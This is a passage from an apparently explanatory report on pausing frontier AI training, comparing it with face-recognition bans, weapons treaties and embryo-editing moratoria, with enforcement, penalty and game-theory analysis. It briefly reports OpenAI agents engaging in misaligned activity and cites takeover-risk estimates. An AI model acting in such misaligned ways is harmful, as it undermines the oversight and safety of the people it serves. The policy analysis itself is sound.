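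Sanctions are slow, and the governments that could most easily build a forbidden model are also best able to withstand sanctions. Disruption would be faster but much more dangerous, particularly against a nuclear power. The two leading members would have the most AI chips and the largest say in how to respond to a breach, so neither could expect an impartial authority to punish the other. The main deterrent for each would be the fear that the other would resume development or retaliate.

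The draft's most practical enforcement measure may be its ban on keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 such chips would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations. An owner who assembled 1,000 of them in an unregistered building would break the agreement before training anything, and inspectors could seize the chips without proving what they were for. The limit would need to fall as methods improved, because the same 16 chips could do more each year.

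The table compares what the main powers could stop.

| Power | Status in December 2026 | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| EU powers over general-purpose models | In force | Sale of a finished model in the EU |
| US government requests to developers | Informal practice | Public release, if the developer agrees |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Release, and growth in capabilities beyond a set rate |
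| Amodei's outline | Proposal | Risky training, and early use of a new model in AI research |
| 2025 draft treaty | Proposal | Training above 10^24 operations, and large unmonitored groups of chips |

### What a breach leaves behind

If a police force plans to scan a square with face recognition for 90 days and a court stops it after 30, the court prevents two-thirds of the scanning. Officers can then delete the watchlist and the stored templates, and people who walk through the square the next day are as anonymous as they were before the cameras went up.

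The effects on people who have already been scanned are harder to reverse. Someone who is wrongfully arrested may lose a job, and the arrest can stay on record after prosecutors drop the charges. If the police have learned who attended a demonstration, they still know after deleting the file. A later government could also search footage of a march recorded under an earlier one. But the damage is mostly limited to people whom the police scanned or might have scanned, and compensation can repair some of it.

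A training run is different because most of its value to the developer and most of its danger come from the finished model. An authority that stops a 90-day run on day 30 prevents the forbidden model from existing, but one that arrives on day 91 has to find and secure the finished model. An early stop is incomplete if the developer keeps the copy saved on day 30, because it can later resume from that copy and finish in another 60 days.

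A finished model is easy to copy. A model with 500 billion weights takes up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and someone could send it to another country in a little over two hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The regulator can order the developer to delete every copy, as the FTC did with Rite Aid, but nobody can inspect every hard drive in the world, and the order cannot bind someone who has stolen a copy. It is most likely to work if the developer cooperates and nobody else has the model.

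The developer's staff would also still know how they had trained the model. Suppose three-quarters of a project's computing went to finding the right methods, mostly through experiments that failed, and the rest went to the final training run. Somebody who knew which methods had worked could repeat the project with a quarter of the computing. The model may also have produced training data, code or research results that are still useful, and another developer could use its answers to train a smaller model.

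Legal procedures designed for use bans are often too slow to stop a forbidden training run. San Francisco has 30 days to correct a violation before anyone can sue it, which is reasonable for a city that may have misunderstood its own ordinance. But the largest data centres could pass 10^26 operations in under three days, so a developer given the same 30 days could complete ten forbidden runs before anyone could sue. An effective authority would need to approve large runs before they began, or be able to cut off the chips immediately and ask a court to confirm the decision afterwards.

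An authority that acts early to prevent a breach will sometimes stop harmless work. The disruption is moderate if the authority can lift the order within days and the developer can resume from a saved copy. The ease of restarting a run helps here, because a mistaken week-long pause delays the work by only a week, whereas letting a dangerous run finish may be impossible to undo.

### How much penalties can still deter

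The prospect of a penalty can also prevent breaches, but only if the penalty is large enough. The July version of the FRONTIER Act set a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). That penalty was for breaches of duties such as publishing reports, and Trahan has since revised the bill. If a law applied the same penalty to a forbidden 90-day training run, counted as one continuing violation, the developer would owe at most $90 million. Operating a one-gigawatt data centre for that long would cost more than twice as much, at Epoch AI's estimate of about $0.9 billion a year. A developer that expected to earn billions from the model could treat the penalty as a modest extra expense.

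A fine linked to turnover would be harder to ignore, but even the largest fine can't take more than the company has. Suppose a company worth $200 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most 1% of $200 billion, or $2 billion, so other people bear nine-tenths of the risk. The economist Steven Shavell described this in his 1986 paper "The Judgment Proof Problem", and it is a standard argument for regulating dangerous activities in advance as well as through lawsuits.

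Amodei accepts a version of that argument. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with safety legislation, but that liability alone is not enough. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, agrees on both points.

Penalties should still work on companies that train models to sell. If no business could lawfully buy a forbidden model, it would be worth much less, and investors would be reluctant to pay for it. Personal penalties, such as prison for executives who authorised a training run, would be harder to treat as a business expense. Neither measure would have much effect on a government that wanted the model for itself, or on a company that expected to use it in secret to build something better.

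## Competitive pressure on each kind of pause

Penalties matter less when people would keep a rule anyway, which depends partly on what their rivals do. A city that gives up face recognition loses about the same whether or not other cities do, but a developer that stops training loses much more if its rivals continue.

### What a rival's choice changes

The numbers in the two tables below are invented for illustration. The first table shows how well a city does, in arbitrary units, if face recognition is worth 3 to its police and freedom from it is worth 4 to its residents.

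| | Neighbouring city uses it | Neighbouring city bans it |
|---|---|---|
| City uses face recognition | 3 | 3 |
| City bans face recognition | 4 | 4 |

With the ban, the city loses 3 units of policing in both columns, so the council can decide without guessing what the neighbours will do. If residents valued their privacy at 2 instead of 4, the council would do better to keep the technology, whatever the neighbours did.

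The second table shows how well an AI developer does. The same numbers could describe a state.

| | Rival stops training | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer stops training | 8 | 0 |
| Developer continues | 6 | 3 |

If two rival developers both stop, neither falls behind the other and neither builds a dangerous model. If only one stops, it loses its lead, and its rival may build the dangerous model anyway.

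Stopping is therefore the better choice only if a developer expects its rival to stop too. If the developer thinks the chance of that is p, stopping is worth 8p on average, and continuing is worth 6p + 3(1 − p). The two are equal when p is 0.6, so the developer needs to be at least 60% sure that its rival will stop. With four independent rivals, any one of which could spoil the result by continuing, it would need to be about 88% sure of each.

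Game theorists call this an assurance game. Verification helps by giving each side reason to believe the other has stopped. If the payoff for continuing alone rises from the 6 in the table to 9, each developer does better by continuing whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer 8 each to 3 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone cannot solve it. A penalty of 2 units for continuing would turn it back into an assurance game, and a penalty of more than 3 would make stopping the better choice whatever the rival does.

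Which version is closer to the truth depends largely on how dangerous developers think the next model will be. Developers who expect it to cause a disaster have little reason to want to build it first, while those who expect a very profitable product have a strong reason to continue while their rivals wait.

Rivals can also slow down in small steps, each watching what the others do before slowing further. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written a week after the July 2026 employees' letter, suggests that companies could do this if they all trusted the same outside assessments of risk. But it calls the arrangement very fragile, since any frontier company could abandon it and restart the race.

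### Crime and politics

Use bans come under pressure too, mainly from crime and politics. New Orleans banned police face recognition in 2020 and loosened the ban in 2022. In 2025, two council members tried to loosen it again. An attack on Bourbon Street had killed 14 people on 1 January, and ten inmates escaped from the local jail on 16 May. Between the two events, the police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, suspended Project NOLA's live alerts to officers.

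The draft ordinance would have made New Orleans the first US city to formally authorise continuous face scanning by police, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real-time facial recognition legislation*. Police and partners such as Project NOLA could have scanned live video for suspects, missing people and anyone under active investigation, but would have had to report their watchlists, matches, arrests and accuracy to the council every quarter. A business group backed wider use of the technology, partly so that the city could match federal agencies. About 70% of residents reportedly supported police use of face recognition in investigations, though some may not have wanted police to scan everyone on the street. The ACLU of Louisiana opposed the draft and asked for a new moratorium.

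The attack is weak evidence for the ordinance. The alerts were still running on 1 January, so the attack cannot show what the city lost by later switching them off, and live recognition finds only people already on a watchlist. The jail escape is better evidence because Project NOLA used face recognition to track at least one escapee. But the suspension applied only to the city's own police, so it had not stopped Project NOLA from doing this.

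Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash* reported that in July Kirkpatrick complained to a council committee of a "double standard", because state and federal agencies were still receiving the alerts. The first table is based on the assumption that a ban frees residents from scanning, but the choices of other agencies do matter when they work in the same place. If another agency scans the same streets, the value of a ban to residents might fall from 4 to 1, below the 3 that the police would gain by using the technology.

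The draft ordinance disappeared from the council's agenda in June after civil rights groups objected, and in July the council was still waiting for a new hearing. The older restrictions seem to have survived, since Stanley of the ACLU still described live alerts as contrary to city law in 2026. Officers also kept working with Project NOLA after the suspension, so the pressure for live recognition in New Orleans led more to evasion of the restrictions than to their repeal.

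Virginia openly loosened its restriction on police face recognition after only a year. A 2021 law stopped local police from using the technology unless the state legislature expressly authorised it. In 2022 the legislature authorised it for a list of purposes that included identifying suspects and missing people, and set a minimum accuracy for the software. The reversal was partial, and in 2025 Biometric Update still listed Virginia among the states that forbid live recognition by police. The change was also roughly how a moratorium is supposed to end, with lawmakers setting conditions before they allow the technology back.

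Britain has had no moratorium on face recognition to reverse, because the government did not impose the one that a House of Commons committee asked for in 2019. In January 2026, the Home Office announced that it would increase the number of police vans with live face recognition from 10 to 50 and make them available to every force in England and Wales. Greater Manchester's deployment that July led to six arrests in about four hours, which helps to explain the technology's appeal. The police can count and publicise the arrests, while each of the other 25,000 or so people whose faces the cameras registered loses only a little privacy.

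This pressure can end a ban, but it doesn't easily spread to other places. If New Orleans authorised live alerts, police in Portland might cite the decision, but Portland would lose no more by keeping its ban than it did before. When a developer resumes training, however, all its rivals immediately have more to lose by stopping.

### What developers said and did in 2026

The July letter from AI company employees reflected this difficulty. It called for an international effort that would make it easier for companies and countries to slow down together, and did not ask the employees' own companies to slow down alone.

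On 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, but it could not take the other two alone.

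OpenAI's restraint resulted more from setbacks. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) lists failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release among the setbacks that delayed at least one frontier company, OpenAI, by weeks to months. OpenAI has also notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. Parrack argues that a steadier pace might therefore be little or no slower overall if it prevented such failures. In the second table, a developer that stopped alone would then do better than 0.

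Anthropic announced its largest voluntary steps on 30 November. It was delaying its next pretraining run by at least six weeks (to January), trying out the 14-day wait, and pausing the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the software that detects misuse. According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

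Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial, because leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over a rival. The day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, so at least one rival showed no clear sign of waiting.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, less than two weeks after its stock market debut, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A one-day rise can have many causes, but this one suggests that a short delay need not frighten shareholders. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, had explained the September call more cynically, suggesting that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales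 pitch.

In the same November essay, Amodei argued that competition can also spread good practice. Anthropic instructs recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in it. This "Race to the Top" works better for a company in the lead, but Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore racing towards superintelligence in order to run the Race to the Top, and so encourages its rivals to join both races.

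### Anthropic's speed when it called for a slowdown

Anthropic's AI development was accelerating while Amodei was asking the industry to slow down. METR examined the company from mid-August to late October and published its findings on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

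The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. But METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

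METR finished its work before Anthropic announced the November measures, so its findings cannot show whether the measures worked. They do indicate how large a speedup the measures have to offset. If Anthropic is working at twice its former pace, it could stop completely for six weeks and still make as much progress in the remaining 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in 92 weeks.

Competition also limited what METR could publish. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might give others "a road map" for going faster. This concern is reasonable, but it is a serious obstacle to a voluntary slowdown because rivals need evidence that Anthropic has slowed down before they can safely follow, and some of the best evidence could help them speed up.

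### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project has estimated the effects of the November proposals, using its own model of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, assumes that the 60 to 90 day waiting period Amodei wants the law to require begins in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model, however small. Lifland calls this assumption generous, since a real rule would probably cover only large improvements. The results are medians of wide distributions.

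In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. For comparison, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimated the effect of limiting companies to using 15% of their compute to improve capabilities.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
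| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90 day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90 day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
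| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | The "intelligence explosion", or runaway progress as AI improves AI | About a year |

The six-week delay achieves so little because Anthropic's staff and models can spend the time finding better methods for the run that starts in January. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay, but the true figure would have to be many times larger to change the conclusion.

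A waiting period has more effect because it applies again to each new model. Each wait delays research by less than its full length, since researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If six successive models each had a 60-day wait, and research ran at 65% of its normal speed during the waits, each wait would delay research by 21 days, for a total of 126. The AI Futures model is more complicated, but this example shows how a 60-day wait could cause a delay of about four months.

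These estimates come from people who favour much stronger measures. The results for superintelligence come from the same model, so they are not an independent check. The estimates also depend on the leading company following the rule throughout. If Anthropic alone waits 14 days and a competitor is two weeks behind, the date when somebody first automates AI research may hardly change.

The 14-day wait could still be worthwhile as practice. Lifland welcomes it partly for that reason, and Amodei has said it may get longer. The AI Futures Project had earlier suggested a far stricter rule, under which companies would wait perhaps nine months after a model finished training before using it to help with AI research.

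### Whether to stop alone

Amodei rejects a full pause on the grounds that AI will bring great benefits, that it can be built safely, and that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible.

The argument about authoritarian states has support in the US government. After the November summit with China, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) adds the practical objection that halting and then resuming in a worse position would be a "blunder". Leicht is more sympathetic to pacing, but complains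 that nobody has settled what it means.

These critics expect the United States to end up in the right-hand column of the second table. If China would continue whatever the United States did, halting would be worth 0 to the United States and continuing would be worth 3.

Lifland still proposes that the United States pause AI research and development first, as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, perhaps along the lines of the group's Plan A or the 2025 draft treaty by Scher and other researchers. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing, and would look for ways to slow China down.

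This plan is a bet that a visible pause makes China more likely to stop. The AI Futures Project suggests that during the pause, the government could require companies to use all their computing to serve customers, so they would keep earning money from existing models. It thinks the government could impose this requirement with little preparation.

The group also argues that a unilateral American pause might not give China the lead. Much Chinese progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms discovered by American companies, so a pause in the United States would slow China too. American companies are also far from secure against a foreign state, so if they raced to build a superhuman system, Chinese spies might steal it almost at once. A pause spent improving security could leave the United States with a larger usable lead.

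The group accepts that these arguments support a temporary pause much better than a long one. In an illustrative example, it puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if development goes ahead at full speed, and around 40% under regulation that still keeps the United States ahead of China. Anyone who believed numbers like these would want an international agreement, because even the lower risk is terrifying. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead would allow. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so his position depends less on China's cooperation.

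In August, the group was divided about when to begin. Some members thought that aggressive pacing would clearly be good straight away, while others thought it would be neutral or only slightly good. By December, Lifland was presenting an immediate pause as the group's view.

### How large the American lead is

The downside of trying a pause depends on how much of the American lead over China it would use up. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The AI Futures Project puts the current lead at about 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. This implies that China would advance at one-third to two-thirds of the recent American pace once it had no new American work to copy.

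A six-month halt would then use about half of the catching-up time, and a two-year halt would exceed it. On these figures, a national rule might be easier for companies to bear than a voluntary pause. A single American company that stopped for three months could lose its place to another American company, while the country would still be ahead of China. By asking Congress for rules that bind the whole industry, Amodei is trying to remove the domestic part of this competitive pressure.

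Parrack considers the lead in research less important than the lead in computing power, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China. Suppose China has 1 unit of computing power and uses half of it for research. The United States could match that research with half a unit and have 8.5 units left for other work, 17 times as much as China's remaining half.

More computing power also speeds up research, but less than proportionately. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If the two countries became equally capable during a pause, an American company working at full speed could in principle regain the lead.

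However, the advantage could shrink if China pooled its computing in one project while American companies competed with each other, or if export controls failed. A compute advantage is also of little use if the other side can steal the finished model. Parrack, like the AI Futures Project, wants companies to spend part of the time on security. Mowshowitz disagrees with Amodei about much else but agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

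Control of the chip supply may also give the United States bargaining power. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a March 2026 essay, argues that frontier AI's dependence on a very specific supply chain gives governments significant leverage, but it presents domestic regulation as more promising than international agreements.

### Talks between the United States and China

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. In September they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Such a channel could help each side explain an incident before the other mistook it for an attack, but it does not limit which AI systems either side may train.

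The Shenzhen meeting went little further. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for AI to remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement to establish basic safeguards, but the leaders did not specifically define the superintelligence they had discussed.

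*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that chips remained in dispute. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. For people who want to preserve the American lead, these restrictions make a slowdown less risky. But China may see them as an attempt to hold it back while American companies continue, which would make it harder to persuade Beijing that an American pause was sincere.

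The most specific result reported from Shenzhen concerned a use of AI. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own. Such an agreement would not limit which models either country could train.

Bessent also said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", which is doubtful. An army that waits for a person to approve each major action may be slower than an enemy that does not, so each side's willingness to wait depends on what it expects of the other. The incentives are closer to those in the developer's table than to those in the city's, even though the rule restricts only a use.

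## Weapons and biology: where use and development were restricted separately

Governments and scientists have restricted use and development separately in weapons and biology. These cases offer a rough test of whether experience with one kind of rule predicts how well the other will work. The longest record is for chemical and biological weapons. A 1925 treaty banned their use in war, and a 1972 treaty banned developing or stockpiling biological weapons. A 1993 treaty banned both the use and development of chemical weapons, and introduced inspections.

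### The Geneva Protocol

Delegates met in Geneva in 1925 to regulate the arms trade. Poison gas had been one of the horrors of the First World War, but no rule limited trade in it, according to Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015). The United States proposed restricting exports. This was hard to arrange because the same chemicals and factories served peaceful industry, and countries without a chemical industry feared losing access to the chemicals. The delegates instead banned the use of gas in war, as France suggested, and extended the ban to bacteriological weapons at Poland's suggestion.

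The resulting Geneva Protocol left countries free to develop, make and stockpile the weapons, and had no means of verification. It bound only the countries that joined, and only in wars with each other. Many joined on condition that they could retaliate in kind, which turned it into an agreement not to use the weapons first, as NTI's *Geneva Protocol* explains. Some signatories took decades to ratify it, including Japan (1970) and the United States (1975).

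Grunden and Tuovinen (2025), in *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, judge the protocol a qualified success at best. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935. Japan used chemical weapons in China more than 2,000 times during its war there and spread diseases, killing or injuring tens to hundreds of thousands of people, mostly civilians. Iraq gassed Iranian troops and its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s.

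Gas leaves recognisable injuries, and Ethiopia protested to the League of Nations within weeks of Italy's first large gas attacks, but Italy continued them. After the Second World War, the United States gave the leaders of Japan's biological weapons programme immunity from prosecution in exchange for their research data.

Biological attacks are harder to recognise because an outbreak can look natural. In 1952, during the Korean War, communist governments accused the United States of spreading disease. Documents from Russian archives suggest that Soviet, Chinese and North Korean agents fabricated the evidence, but historians still disagree about this. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether anyone has broken even a ban on use.

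All the major powers continued to develop the forbidden weapons, which may have helped the ban on their use to hold. Germany had the new nerve gases sarin and tabun but did not use them on the battlefield. Grunden and Tuovinen think Hitler probably feared retaliation or found the weapons impractical. If he feared retaliation, the use ban held partly because both sides had the weapons. A country that obeys a development ban cannot threaten to retaliate with the banned weapons, so it needs some other way to deter its rivals from cheating.

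The protocol also drew attention to biological weapons. Shiro Ishii, the army microbiologist who founded Japan's programme, read the Japanese delegation's report on the protocol and argued that nobody would have banned the weapons unless they had great potential.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Richard Nixon ended the US offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, before any treaty required it. According to *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999), the US military had accepted seven agents for use, and plants such as the one at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could produce 650 tons of agent a month. Nixon's decision gave impetus to the Biological Weapons Convention, which countries signed in April 1972 and which came into force in March 1975. The convention forbids developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but provides for no inspections. A member that suspects another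 can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the agreement but considered it worthless, and did not believe that the United States would be foolish enough to disarm. A real, public halt by one side therefore failed to reassure the other, which had no way to check it. Inspections might have helped, although some Soviet officials saw cheating as an advantage in itself. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an influential biochemist, thought genetic engineering offered a way around arms treaties.

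In April 1974, Leonid Brezhnev ordered the creation of Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories. Davis puts it at 52 sites and at least 50,000 people, with another 15,000 in the defence ministry's facilities, while Grunden and Tuovinen give 47 sites and more than 30,000 people, and up to 60,000 in the Soviet programme as a whole. Genuine civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any site. By 1985 the Soviet military had intercontinental missiles that could carry plague.

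The clearest early clue came in April 1979, when a military facility in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax through a badly maintained air filter, killing at least 68 people. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated livestock feed and refused to let Western observers inspect the site. American and Russian scientists confirmed only in 1992 that the victims had inhaled the anthrax.

Western governments learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad institute, who defected in 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), it was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. The American and British governments protested formally in May 1990. According to a University of Maryland (2019) presentation, Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior Biopreparat official, later recalled handing the programme's written denial to a deputy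 foreign minister, who said he knew none of it was true. A British and American team first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Alibekov defected in 1992. President Boris Yeltsin declared the programme over that year, but the two governments were still challenging Russia about it in 1993. Davis wrote in 1999 that Western experts had never been able to visit some of the defence ministry's facilities.

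No insider revealed the Biopreparat programme in the 15 years before Pasechnik's defection, which suggests that it is risky to rely on insiders to report a breach. If Biopreparat had an average of 25,000 staff during that time, they worked 375,000 person-years before one of them revealed the programme. At that rate, a secret project with 200 staff would have about a 0.05% chance of exposure in a year, compared with 87% in the earlier illustration. However, many Biopreparat employees knew little about the whole programme, the KGB watched them, and they could not travel abroad. People in a freer country would probably talk sooner.

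The Soviet Union is also the most direct test of whether compliance with a ban on use predicts compliance with a ban on development. It joined the Geneva Protocol in 1928, and no independent source has confirmed an allegation that it used tularemia, a bacterial disease, at the battle of Stalingrad. As far as anyone can show, it kept its promise not to use biological weapons first but broke its promise not to develop them, and did so on an enormous scale.

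Iraq, which had signed the convention but not ratified it, also built a secret programme, partly with equipment from civilian plants such as vaccine factories. Iraq later said it had readied 25 missiles with biological warheads by the end of 1990. UN inspectors had unusually wide powers there after Iraq's defeat in 1991, but Iraq did not admit to making the weapons until 1995.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

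The Chemical Weapons Convention, concluded in 1993 and in force since 1997, bans both the use of chemical weapons and their development, production and stockpiling. Members must declare and destroy their weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects military sites and also commercial plants that handle certain chemicals. Companies may still make dangerous chemicals for peaceful purposes, provided the types and amounts fit those purposes.

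Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention worked well for the weapons that governments declared. Members destroyed about 72,000 tonnes, and the United States, the last with a declared stockpile, finished in July 2023. Hidden weapons were harder to police, and concealment is also the main worry in plans to verify a halt to AI training. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but its air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW held Syria responsible within seven months, and Russia blocked action at the Security Council. The convention lets any member demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

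Negotiators spent more than six years trying to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and might expose biotechnology companies' secrets. Biological weapons are also harder to inspect for than chemical ones. A militarily useful chemical arsenal requires factories and many tonnes of material, while a government can destroy its stock of germs and regrow it from a small sample, using equipment that also makes vaccines. The success of chemical inspections therefore depended on the physical nature of the weapons as well as on political will.

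### Edited embryos and edited children

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm and then starting a pregnancy, so that the child and later generations can inherit the change. Scientists can also make the same edit in a laboratory without starting a pregnancy. Many countries regulate these acts separately. A ban on edited pregnancies is a use ban, while a ban on editing embryos in the laboratory is closer to a development halt.

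*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 106 countries and found that 96 had relevant policies. Of those 96, 11 permitted germline editing in the laboratory, 23 prohibited it (four with exceptions), six had unclear rules and 56 had no policy on it, according to Dalhousie University (2020). Countries agreed much more about using germline editing to start a pregnancy. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) reports from the same survey that no country allowed this and 70 had clear policies against it.

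In 2015, Huang Junjiu's team at Sun Yat-sen University in China became the first to edit human embryos, using embryos that could not have developed into children. Some Western scientists condemned the experiment, and others proposed a moratorium on such work. But research groups kept publishing embryo studies, as *Genome Editing in Medicine* notes, and more than ten papers appeared within five years. Zou and colleagues write that the controversy has disappeared in many countries. The voluntary limit on research weakened quickly, while the rule against starting pregnancies with edited embryos had much wider support.

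The known breach of that rule came in 2018, when He Jiankui, a Chinese researcher, announced the birth of twin girls. He had edited their embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV, which their father had. A third edited child was born later. Chinese guidelines already prohibited embryo editing research for reproductive purposes, according to *The Ethics of Human Embryo Editing via CRISPR-Cas9 Technology*. He Jiankui and two collaborators forged ethics documents to get around them. A journalist at MIT Technology Review discovered the project through a clinical trial registry, and He Jiankui then released videos about the twins.

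In December 2019, a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. He was charged with practising medicine illegally because China had no specific law against creating a gene-edited child. China later amended its criminal law to forbid implanting edited embryos. Punishing those responsible could not undo the edits, which the children may pass on.

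In March 2019, Eric Lander, Feng Zhang, Emmanuelle Charpentier and other scientists called in the journal *Nature* for a global moratorium, not a permanent ban, on clinical use of human germline editing. BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* describes the proposal as an international agreement not to permit edited pregnancies "unless certain conditions are met". The proposal did not cover laboratory research or treatments that change only a patient's own body. A World Health Organization committee agreed that it would be irresponsible for anyone to proceed with clinical use, but did not recommend a moratorium.

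The 2019 proposal did not lead to a treaty. On 27 May 2025, three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies made a stronger version of the same demand, asking for a ten-year global moratorium, according to the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out that the call has no legal force. The organisations' members develop treatments for living patients, so they would lose little from such a moratorium, whereas a scandal might do them serious harm.

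The organisations repeated their position in November 2025 in response to what ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) calls commercial efforts to normalise heritable editing. Manhattan Genomics, a New York start-up, aims to correct harmful mutations in embryos, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos* (2025). Another company, Preventive, says it is still doing preclinical research, but it has looked for sites in countries with more flexible rules, including the United Arab Emirates, according to Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby*. The founder of a third, Origin Genomics, hopes to avoid US federal limits by using state "Right to Try" laws, which are meant to give patients access to unapproved treatments.

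Laboratory research on embryo editing has continued to advance. *Experts call human-embryo-editing study a ‘gateway’ to ethically questionable uses* (Dattaro, 2026) describes an experiment in which Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University edited single-cell embryos with no plan to start a pregnancy. The team used a more precise technique than He Jiankui's and found no chromosomal abnormalities or large deletions in the embryos. The embryos survived when the researchers delivered the editing tool as a protein, but stopped developing when they used RNA. The team considers clinical use premature but says the work may be a step towards it.

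Allowing research while banning use has a weakness, because researchers gradually solve the safety problems that justified the ban. Supporters then have to rely on ethical objections that fewer people may share. If safety was the only condition, this is how a conditional moratorium is supposed to work. A breach can also weaken the safety argument. Krishanu Saha, a biomedical engineer, told Dattaro that some people had taken He Jiankui's gene-edited twins as evidence of safety because nobody had reported any problems with them.

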